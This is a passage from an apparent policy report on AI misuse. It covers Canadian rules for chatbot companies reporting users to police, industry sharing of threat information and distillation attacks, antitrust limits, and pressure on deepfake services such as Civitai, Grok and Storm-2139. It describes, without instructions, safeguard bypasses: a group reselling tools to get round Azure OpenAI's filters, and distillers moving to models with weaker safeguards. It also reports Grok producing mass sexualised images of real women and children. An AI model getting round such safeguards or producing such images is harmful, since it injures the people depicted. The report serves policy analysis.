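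The bill also lets employees complain confidentially to the Commission about how their company carries out its duties. Only "a person in Canada" may make such a submission, so a reviewer elsewhere whose managers have refused to call the police could not use it. The plaintiffs say that nearly everyone who dealt with the Tumbler Ridge account was in California.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said the law could not come soon enough, though it fell short of what the province wanted. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year. Much of the argument has been about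 the definition of hatred and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

The new regulator may need 12 to 18 months or longer after the bill passes before it can issue rules or guidance. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that an opposition member of parliament attributed this estimate to the government. Companies are therefore unlikely to have official guidelines on calling the RCMP before 2028.

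### A legal duty to report

Eby wants a national minimum threshold for reporting to the police that applies to every company, with consequences for those that ignore it. Such a legal duty would have obvious appeal for the families in Tumbler Ridge, because managers could not lawfully keep quiet about a credible threat that their reviewers had found.

The danger is that companies would report too much, as Amazon did with suspected abuse images. If the law again punished only failures to report, a company would be safer reporting a user it was unsure about than clearing them.

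The police would then have to sort the flags. If 20 million of the billion users in the example lived in Canada, the software would flag about 20 people planning violence and 20,000 who were not. If companies sent the RCMP even a tenth of these flags without sorting them first, it would receive about 2,000 files, perhaps two of them on people planning violence. Each file would concern a possible killing, so officers could not safely ignore it. They would have less time for reports from teachers and relatives, who often know much more about the person than a chatbot company does.

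A duty would also intrude on privacy beyond the conversations referred to the police, because employees would have to read many more than they referred. Bill C-34 does not require companies to search for harmful content, but the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian campaign group, argues that responses to Tumbler Ridge may violate the right to protection from unreasonable search. It also objects to Bill C-22, which would let the police obtain a subscriber's details on reasonable suspicion instead of reasonable belief. With both a duty and C-22 in force, a company's mistaken referral might give the police enough suspicion to obtain a user's details.

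The risk of unreasonable searches is serious enough for the government to address it. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection from unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages, although this does not mean the bill violates that right.

A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. Parliament could require a report only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and believes that a user seriously intends to kill or injure someone. It could protect companies that clear a user after a careful review, even if they turn out to be wrong. It could also penalise those that send unreviewed flags. Companies could still choose not to review conversations, so the law would also need a minimum standard for review.

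### A published threshold

A common published threshold would burden the police less without a duty to report than with one, because companies would have less reason to refer doubtful cases. Publishing the threshold would also let users know in advance what might lead to a police visit. At present, a user of two chatbots may face two different standards without knowing either.

Attackers could learn from a published threshold what to avoid saying, but this matters less than it would for fraud. The scammers in Poipet used ChatGPT as part of a business and would study the rules, whereas someone in a violent crisis may not think to. A careful planner could already avoid saying anything incriminating or use an open-weight model at home. The rules could also describe the level of danger without revealing the words or patterns the software looks for.

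A more serious objection is that guidelines may put almost as much pressure on companies as a legal duty would. An Epoch Times article about the bill warns that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will make AI companies overcautious. This fear looks exaggerated judging by the bill's text, which attaches no explicit penalty to ignoring the guidelines on calling the RCMP. But no company would want to explain after a massacre why it had departed from official guidance, and a company with a lower yearly count of referrals than its competitors would also be tempted to make more.

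The Commission could counter this by asking for the results of referrals along with their number. A company that made 300 referrals, of which the police found 200 worth pursuing, would look better than one that made 3,000 with the same number worth pursuing. The RCMP would have to tell companies how cases ended, at least in general terms. This would also help reviewers improve, because they would learn which of their referrals were mistakes.

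### No reporting without a court order

Some critics would prefer that companies not report users on their own initiative. In a March op-ed titled "More Transparency Not Police Reporting", Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that proposals to cover chatbots in an online harms law could revive the surveillance fears that had made the government rethink an earlier plan. Under the strictest form of this position, companies could hand over a conversation only when a court orders it.

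This gives users the most privacy. A judge would decide whether the police had good enough grounds, so neither an overcautious company nor an overzealous officer could act alone. The police would not receive large numbers of tips, and people could tell a chatbot about violent thoughts without wondering whether a company employee might report them.

The drawback is that the police must already suspect someone before they can ask for an order, and they usually have no way of knowing that a dangerous conversation exists. In Tumbler Ridge, a strict rule would have required OpenAI to do what it did even if every reviewer had been certain that an attack was coming. Few people would defend that result if a user had named a school and a date.

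An exception for emergencies would cover the clearest cases, but people would still disagree about the threshold for reporting. OpenAI's old requirement of credible and imminent planning was much like an emergency exception, and the company decided that the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet it. Opponents of police reporting have to accept that a narrow exception will sometimes miss a killer. They can reasonably reply that a free society accepts the same risk when it stops the police from reading everyone's letters.

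### People who need help

People with violent thoughts have the most to lose from a badly chosen threshold for reporting users to the police. A new mother may have unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby that horrify her and that she has no wish to act on. She may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor, but if she believes the company might report her, she may tell nobody. A narrow, published threshold would probably frighten off fewer people like her than a broad duty to report, because they could check that the threshold did not apply to them. A ban on reporting without a court order would frighten off the fewest.

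The size of this effect is uncertain. Many users don't know that employees may read their conversations, and some who do know will keep talking anyway. But those who stop may include a few dangerous people, so a stricter reporting rule could prevent some attacks while making others harder to detect.

Bill C-34 includes a milder step that comes before police involvement. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to end the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available right then. OpenAI is also introducing a feature that can end conversations in which a user fixates on hurting another person. The new mother may get help this way without a police record, provided the software refers her to a counsellor and doesn't just cut her off. A determined attacker can ignore the referral and open another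 chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another account.

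## Sharing threat information through the Frontier Model Forum

When a banned user moves to another company's chatbot, the new company normally doesn't know about the ban. It may also see too little of the user's activity to become suspicious, because an operation can divide its work among several AI services.

Anthropic describes one such operation in its September 2026 threat report. A network of dating apps had about three AI personas for every real person and charged users for messages. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the gig workers who played the real matches, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI developers what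 it had found. Without that warning, the maker of the image model might have seen only a large number of portrait requests, with no sign of the deception.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, gives AI companies a permanent channel for some kinds of warning.

### The 2025 agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. It now has six members, including Amazon and Meta, according to its executive director (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information voluntarily with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

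- vulnerabilities: flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak;
- threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, which can include information about who is responsible;
- capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

Only the second category is mainly about people. The agreement is also meant for major risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't seem to cover ordinary fraud. A developer that caught the fake investment adviser would probably have to warn its competitors directly, as WhatsApp warned OpenAI about the scammers in Cambodia.

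In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Such sharing carries little risk for users, because a company can protect its model against a jailbreak without knowing who discovered it. The update does not give the number of warnings about users or how many led to bans.

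The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

### Distillation

In April 2026 the Forum's work reportedly expanded to include distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. For example, a company that wants a cheap model that is good at programming can send a stronger model a million programming problems, save the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is much easier than paying people to write a million solutions.

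Distillation is often legitimate. Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics commonly distil other companies' models for research. The leading American developers object when someone distils their models to build a competing product, which their terms forbid.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own services. Anthropic gave much higher figures in September.

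| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was probably more than three times as high. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, but its report includes no replies from them, and outsiders cannot examine the account records.

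Some of the accounts would have been hard to spot individually. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which many office workers would exceed. Anthropic therefore has to look for connections between accounts, such as a shared payment method or network, and may flag innocent customers. Registrars run the same risk when they look for a phisher's other domains.

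Bans did not stop the companies for long. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba moved to a second group, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic saw part of the attack on its competitor because Zhipu was using Claude to grade the other model's answers. A warning from Anthropic would have been useful to the competitor.

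It is less clear how much the companies have cooperated against distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, describes an alliance announced on 6 April by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, but Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) attributes the news to unnamed sources. Two months later Meserole told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" (transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). At that point the alliance was much more limited than the headlines suggested.

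### Public safety and trade secrets

The companies present distillation as a danger to the public. A copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier releases it as an open-weight model, nobody can ban the people who misuse it. Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation can help transfer dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges used to train the copy contain little about those subjects.

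But a company that spends billions on a model also has a commercial reason to stop others from copying it cheaply. The way companies treat researchers suggests that this reason matters a great deal. According to Toner, people largely accept distillation by academics as long as it doesn't produce a commercial competitor. An academic who published a distilled model could remove its safeguards as thoroughly as Moonshot could, so danger alone does not explain how companies decide which distillation to oppose.

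Both motives are probably genuine, but the size of the danger is uncertain. Meserole argues that distillation compounds every other threat from hackers. He told the subcommittee that the gap between American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, which he linked to distillation. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, since it cannot copy a whole model and Chinese engineers also make advances of their own.

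The motive affects what companies may fairly do together. If a user is trying to build a biological weapon, every developer has a good reason to want a warning, and few people would object if all of them turned him away. If a start-up has trained a rival product on Claude's answers, Anthropic can close its account and sue. Anthropic's competitors have no comparable reason to exclude the start-up, though they would also benefit from having one fewer rival. A system that labels both customers "threats" lets companies use the public's fear of the weapon builder to justify excluding the start-up.

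The companies could reduce this risk by stating in each warning about distillation whether the sender has evidence of danger to the public or only of a breach of its terms. Recipients could then ignore warnings that report only a breach. The Trump administration makes a similar distinction. It accuses Moonshot of copying Claude Fable but defends "legitimate AI distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

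### Warnings and boycotts

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

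Companies can probably tell each other about a new jailbreak with little legal risk, but they cannot safely exchange prices, costs or plans for winning customers. The legal risk of sharing warnings about users is somewhere between the two, because usage data has commercial value. If Anthropic told OpenAI that a customer was sending two million suspicious requests a week, OpenAI would also learn that the customer had a large budget for AI.

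A joint refusal to serve someone is riskier than a warning. Suppose a start-up that tests chatbots for hospitals sends the same 50,000 medical questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to compare their answers. Anthropic suspects distillation and warns OpenAI and Google. If OpenAI checks its own records, sees that the start-up is running a test and keeps it as a customer, the warning has done little damage. Google might reach the opposite conclusion and close the account, but each company has still made its own decision, and the start-up can do business with whichever one believes it.

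If the three companies agreed in advance to exclude anyone whom one of them accused, the start-up would lose access to all three models at once. Antitrust lawyers call this a group boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal in themselves. Even without an explicit agreement, the start-up can suffer just as much if every company always bans the people it receives warnings about, and a court might infer an agreement from that pattern.

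Existing law already gives companies some reassurance. According to Just Security, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices, according to FDD. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share signs of a cyber threat, or defences against one, for cybersecurity purposes.

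The 2015 act might cover some distillation. A company that uses stolen access keys to reach Claude looks much like any other intruder, but it is harder to apply a law about hacking to a company that opens accounts under false names and pays for them. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers safety research shared between AI companies, but would prefer Congress to make that explicit.

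### The Senate's proposed exemption

In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information in good faith about six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity one of them owns, controls or directs;
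- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weaknesses that let unauthorised users create such dangers, or that benefit one of the four countries.

Fraud is not on the list, so the bill would add no protection for a warning about the fake investment adviser. It might not protect warnings about distillation either. Moonshot is a private company, so American developers might have to prove that the Chinese government directs it or that its copying creates one of the other dangers on the list.

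The exemption is narrow in other ways. A company would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose it had was insubstantial. Anthropic's commercial interest in stopping a competitor could make that difficult. A company that receives information would need internal controls to limit other uses of that information, so OpenAI couldn't pass Anthropic's warning to its sales team.

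*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. But in the bill's text, the ban on boycotts applies to the provision on sharing information and not to a separate provision that would let companies agree to limit the "release, deployment, use" or development of AI if they notify the Justice Department first. Companies might argue that this second provision covers a joint ban on a dangerous user, since such a ban limits the use of AI. The department would have to keep the notice secret from the public, so the start-up in Ohio might never learn why three companies had turned it away. Congress could fix this by extending the ban on boycotts to both provisions.

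### Arguments over the exemption

Just Security published the most detailed case for the bill, by authors whose institute had advised its sponsors. They argue that legal uncertainty deters companies even from cooperation that a court would probably allow. An engineer who finds a flaw affecting a competitor's model needs to tell someone quickly, but a company lawyer may take a long time to approve the call. The government can review a proposed collaboration in advance, but that often takes months. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission added to this uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines for collaboration between competitors.

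According to the paper, new guidelines probably wouldn't be enough, because private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. It points out that companies were still uncertain after the agencies' 2014 statement, so Congress passed the 2015 cybersecurity act 20 months later.

Meserole's testimony supports the claim that companies are being cautious. But they also have other reasons not to help each other, and the paper mentions competition and personal rivalries. A company that didn't want to share anyway could use a lawyer's warning as an excuse. An exemption would help show how much of the reluctance was about the law.

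Opponents reply that companies can already do a lot. Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that current law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies' conduct partly supports him. Forum members have exchanged vulnerabilities and jailbreaks under the 2025 agreement, and Anthropic told other developers about the dating apps, both without an antitrust exemption.

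Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new law creating a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance on what the agencies would allow. One warned of industries with "a long history" of setting anticompetitive standards under the guise of safety. But the survey asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI, so it is weaker evidence against an exemption for sharing warnings.

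Guidance looks like the better first step for warnings about users, because it could come sooner and the agencies could revise it as they learned what companies were sharing. The agencies began asking for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket, but had issued no guidelines on AI security when the bill appeared in July. If companies still refused to share urgent warnings after clear guidance, the case for an exemption would be much stronger. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

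The debate is now tied to a larger one about slowing AI development. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse".

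The administration supports sharing threat warnings, and neither charge is aimed at that practice. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But the worry about moats also applies to shared bans, because the companies that decide who counts as an illicit distiller would themselves lose customers to a cheaper copy.

### What a fair shared list would need

Members of the Forum may exchange information about "potential threat actors". The Forum's public accounts do not describe a list of banned users, but a collection of such information would work much like one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose work Just Security cites, suggests that companies fighting distillation share account details, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashes of prompts.

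Each of these could implicate the start-up in Ohio. It sends identical questions to several companies, automatically and in bulk, so the hashes of its prompts would match. The signals cannot distinguish a company that trains a model on the answers from one that grades them. Anthropic says distillers often use stolen access keys, so the innocent owners of those keys could also end up on the list. The prompts that Moonshot forwarded came from its own customers, who did not know they were using Claude.

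A fair list would need at least five protections:

- Evidence: each entry would state what the user allegedly did, what supports the allegation and whether a person has reviewed it. A recipient would check its own records before closing an account.
- Notice: a user who lost an account partly because of a shared warning would be told so, or told later if immediate notice would spoil an investigation.
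- Correction: a company that discovered a mistake would withdraw its warning, and every recipient would have to reconsider any action based on it.
- Expiry: entries would lapse after a fixed period unless a company renewed them with fresh evidence. An internet address that a distiller used in May may belong to somebody else by August.
- Outside audit: an independent auditor would examine random entries along with the underlying conversations, and publish the share that were wrong.

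The Forum has published none of these. Its progress update mentions sharing protocols that keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, all of which protect the companies. The Forum may have private rules that also protect users, but users cannot rely on rules they have never seen. The Senate bill would limit what companies may do with the information, but it would not give the people the information describes any right to see or correct it.

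Correcting errors matters most when many companies use the list. Suppose it has 10,000 entries and 98% are right. The other 200 users are innocent, and each has accounts with three developers. If all three ban automatically, those users have to appeal 600 wrongful bans, and each company might cite the others' bans as evidence. If the company that made the original mistake had to correct it for everyone, 200 successful appeals would be enough. Evelyn Douek raised much the same concern about shared hashes of terrorist videos in her criticism of "content cartels."

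Companies can fairly object that checking every warning takes time, and that a cyberattack may be over before they finish. In urgent cases, they could restrict an account for a day or two based on a warning alone, but close it only after their own review. The objection to notifying the account holder is also weaker here than it was for the fake investment adviser. A company whose access key has been stolen needs to hear about it quickly, and the start-up in Ohio could clear up the misunderstanding by sending its test results.

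An audit would not have to make anyone's conversations public. Toner describes how an outside auditor could check sensitive information about AI models on a company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and the same arrangement would work for a shared list. The auditor could also check whether warnings about distillation mostly concerned dangerous copies or ordinary competitors.

### Talks on a standards body

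Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held talks in 2026 about creating an AI industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing their technology. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing antitrust law, so such a body might not need an exemption.

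The body could also write the rules for shared warnings and appoint the auditor, since testing standards for models would not help someone who had lost an account because of a mistaken warning. It would be more credible in that role if small developers, researchers and users had votes, because the three companies in the talks all compete with the people they might accuse of distillation. At a minimum, it could publish its rules and how each member voted on them, as the CA/Browser Forum does for certificates.

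## Payment firms, app stores and courts acting against AI services

Shared warnings help only if the company that receives them wants to stop the misuse. If it doesn't, victims and officials can press the companies it depends on, such as its payment processor or the app stores that carry its software. A company whose own service is under attack can also go to court. People have tried all three routes against AI services used to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

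### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai is a site for sharing models that generate images. Many are small add-on files that teach a general image model one thing, such as an art style, a pose or one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models on the site labelled as generating a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads.

Civitai forbade sexual images of real people but hosted models of faces alongside models of sexual acts. Maiberg (2025) explains in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that users downloaded one of each, combined them on their own machines and posted the results elsewhere. Some of the faces belonged to private people. Maiberg had reported on this since 2023, and Civitai's rule had done little to stop it.

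Payment companies had more effect. According to Civitai (2025), they told Civitai in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. That spring the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Much of the banned material was lawful. The concessions did not satisfy the site's card processor, which left on 22 May, a day earlier than Civitai had told users to expect.

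The same day, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. The ban covered even fan art of Indiana Jones, because he looks like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be complete within the week.

So payment companies set the terms of the rule that Civitai wrote. Civitai's announcements name neither the processor that left nor any written rule the site had broken. Civitai's explanation, in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), is that some payment companies class generative AI sites as "high risk", especially if they allow sexual content, even when it is legal and moderated. This is only Civitai's account, and a site that has lost its processor would rather blame the processor's caution than its own moderation.

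Civitai's ban covered even innocent pictures of actors because the abuse took place on users' own computers, where the site could not see it. The abuse required the means to generate both a person's face and a sexual act, so Civitai could prevent it only by withholding one of them. The company said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let people share models of the faces of those who agree.

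Civitai describes no appeal against the processor's decision. It could only look for another processor, and it spent months doing so. The makers of lawful models had even less say, because they took no part in the talks. The number of users who bought the site's currency, Buzz, fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October Civitai opened a separate site without sexual content, Civitai Green, which accepts cards through Stripe. Sogni, a competitor, says on its page *Civitai alternative* that the sexual content moved in April 2026 to another site that takes only cryptocurrency.

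Users organised to save the banned models, and more than 5,000 soon reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the celebrity models *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted. One of the people saving them complained that many thousands could not be backed up, so the ban probably shrank the supply. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted sexual and celebrity models under the same pressure.

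### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025 X began letting users ask Grok to alter real photographs. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

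The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of how many sexualized images Grok made, one by the newspaper and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
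| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center also used AI to help classify its sample, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. As Conger and colleagues describe the methods, neither the Times nor the Center tested whether the person was real or had consented, so the totals may include invented people and users who altered their own pictures, as Musk did.

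The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 in all. With so few examples, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center classified every image correctly.

### Apple's private threat

In January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. Neither company removed the apps. Apple did act privately, according to its 30 January letter to the senators, which NBC News later obtained.

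According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines and asked for a plan to moderate content. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved Grok after more changes.

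X also limited Grok's public image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and the following week said that nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then refused most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private.

Apple's threat may explain some of these changes, but xAI had other reasons to make them. Indonesia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general had opened investigations.

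A private threat lets the developer give way without a public fight, and lets its users keep an app that most of them use for other things. But outsiders could not tell that Apple had applied its rules, and a small developer whose app Apple rejected could not ask for as many chances. The public learned of the threat only because senators had demanded an explanation and a journalist obtained it.

### The smaller "nudify" apps

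Apple and Google had already banned apps that undress people. Google's rules also cover apps that only "claim to undress people", even as a joke. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, tested how well the stores enforced these bans. It uploaded AI-made pictures of women who do not exist and asked each app to undress them. The group's *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, lists 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both.

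Many of the apps were marketed as something else, such as tools for swapping faces or trying on clothes. DreamFace, which Apple's store rated suitable for nine-year-olds, turned a picture of a woman in a sweater into a video of her dancing topless. Together, the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though these figures cover innocent uses as well. The stores take up to 30% of in-app payments.

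After CNBC and the researchers contacted the companies, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. The Tech Transparency Project's second investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, found in April that the stores were still leading people to such apps by running advertisements for some of them in search results and suggesting further search terms. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google another seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

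heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reports that critics suspected the stores of going easy on rich companies with many users. The evidence partly supports this suspicion. Apple removed 28 little-known apps within days of a journalist's call, while Grok stayed in the store through repeated rejections. But Apple gave some of the smaller developers a warning first, and all of these apps had passed review and stayed available until outsiders complained. Grok was the first unpaid result when the researchers searched Apple's store for "nudify".

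More removals would not show that the stores had become better at finding such apps themselves. In *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, Senator Ossoff (2026) asked for more useful figures, namely how many employees look for these apps, how many complaints Apple had received from users, and how many of the apps it had found through its own checks.

The three senators said that Apple and Google had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement, a lawful activity, under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security (Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). If that is right, how quickly the app stores act depends at least partly on who is asking.

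### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using stolen access keys to reach its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The group had built tools to get around the service's safeguards. It resold access along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys itself, but it had no power over the group's website and did not know who the members were. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on laws against hacking, bypassing digital locks and misusing trademarks, among others.

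The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, according to Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI*. Microsoft could then seize the website's domain and redirect the site's traffic to Microsoft investigators. It could also demand evidence early and have evidence preserved where the group hosted its systems (CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*). By the end of February 2025, Microsoft had named four people. It had also identified two suspects in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, Tech Monitor reported.

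In court, Microsoft had to meet requirements that Civitai's payment processor never faced. It had to name the laws it accused the group of breaking, present its evidence to a judge with no stake in the outcome, and put its claims in a document that outsiders can read. A defendant could also come to court and dispute those claims.

The protection is weaker than it sounds, because the court could hardly hear ten people whom nobody had identified. American courts can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but they must normally reconsider the matter within 14 days. Even then, people who sell stolen access are unlikely to appear and identify themselves, so a judge may hear only from Microsoft throughout the case.

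Going to court also took time, most of it before the filing. Microsoft sued about five months after its discovery, and both orders came within roughly two months of the filing. In the meantime, Microsoft had to rely on its own blocks. Civitai, by contrast, lost its processor two days after announcing that the processor would leave.

The seizure led the group's members to argue about who was to blame and whom the lawsuit had named. That is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that they stopped.

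Microsoft has used the same method against ordinary cybercrime. In September 2025 it seized 338 websites linked to a phishing service, RaccoonO365, under an order from a court in New York (Microsoft (2025)). One case can therefore cover hundreds of domains. However, bringing such a case takes a company with its own investigators and lawyers, and few of the women in the images could afford to do it.

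### Why this pressure is blunt

Storm-2139's website existed to serve the scheme, so the public lost little when it went offline. The public would lose more if Civitai or X went offline, because most of what people do there has nothing to do with abuse.

A payment processor cannot separate payments by the kind of content they fund. Civitai's users bought Buzz, the site's virtual currency, and the card statement looked the same whether they spent it on landscapes or pornography. The processor could only serve the whole site or drop it. An app store can inspect an app before approving it, but it cannot block a single prompt. Its strongest sanction, removing the app, would stop everyone from downloading X, including people who want it for the news.

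These companies also have a financial reason to treat small customers more harshly than large ones. Suppose a processor sees a one-in-twenty chance that a customer will involve it in a scandal costing $5 million, for an expected cost of $250,000. It will drop a site that earns it $100,000 a year and keep one that earns it $50 million, even if both cause the same harm.

The best argument for enforcement by private companies is that nothing else had worked. Civitai tolerated models of real people's faces for years, then removed them within days once its income depended on it. xAI's owner was posting bikini pictures made by Grok while women on X were begging for pictures of themselves to be taken down. A regulator's investigation can take many months, but millions of images appeared in less than two weeks.

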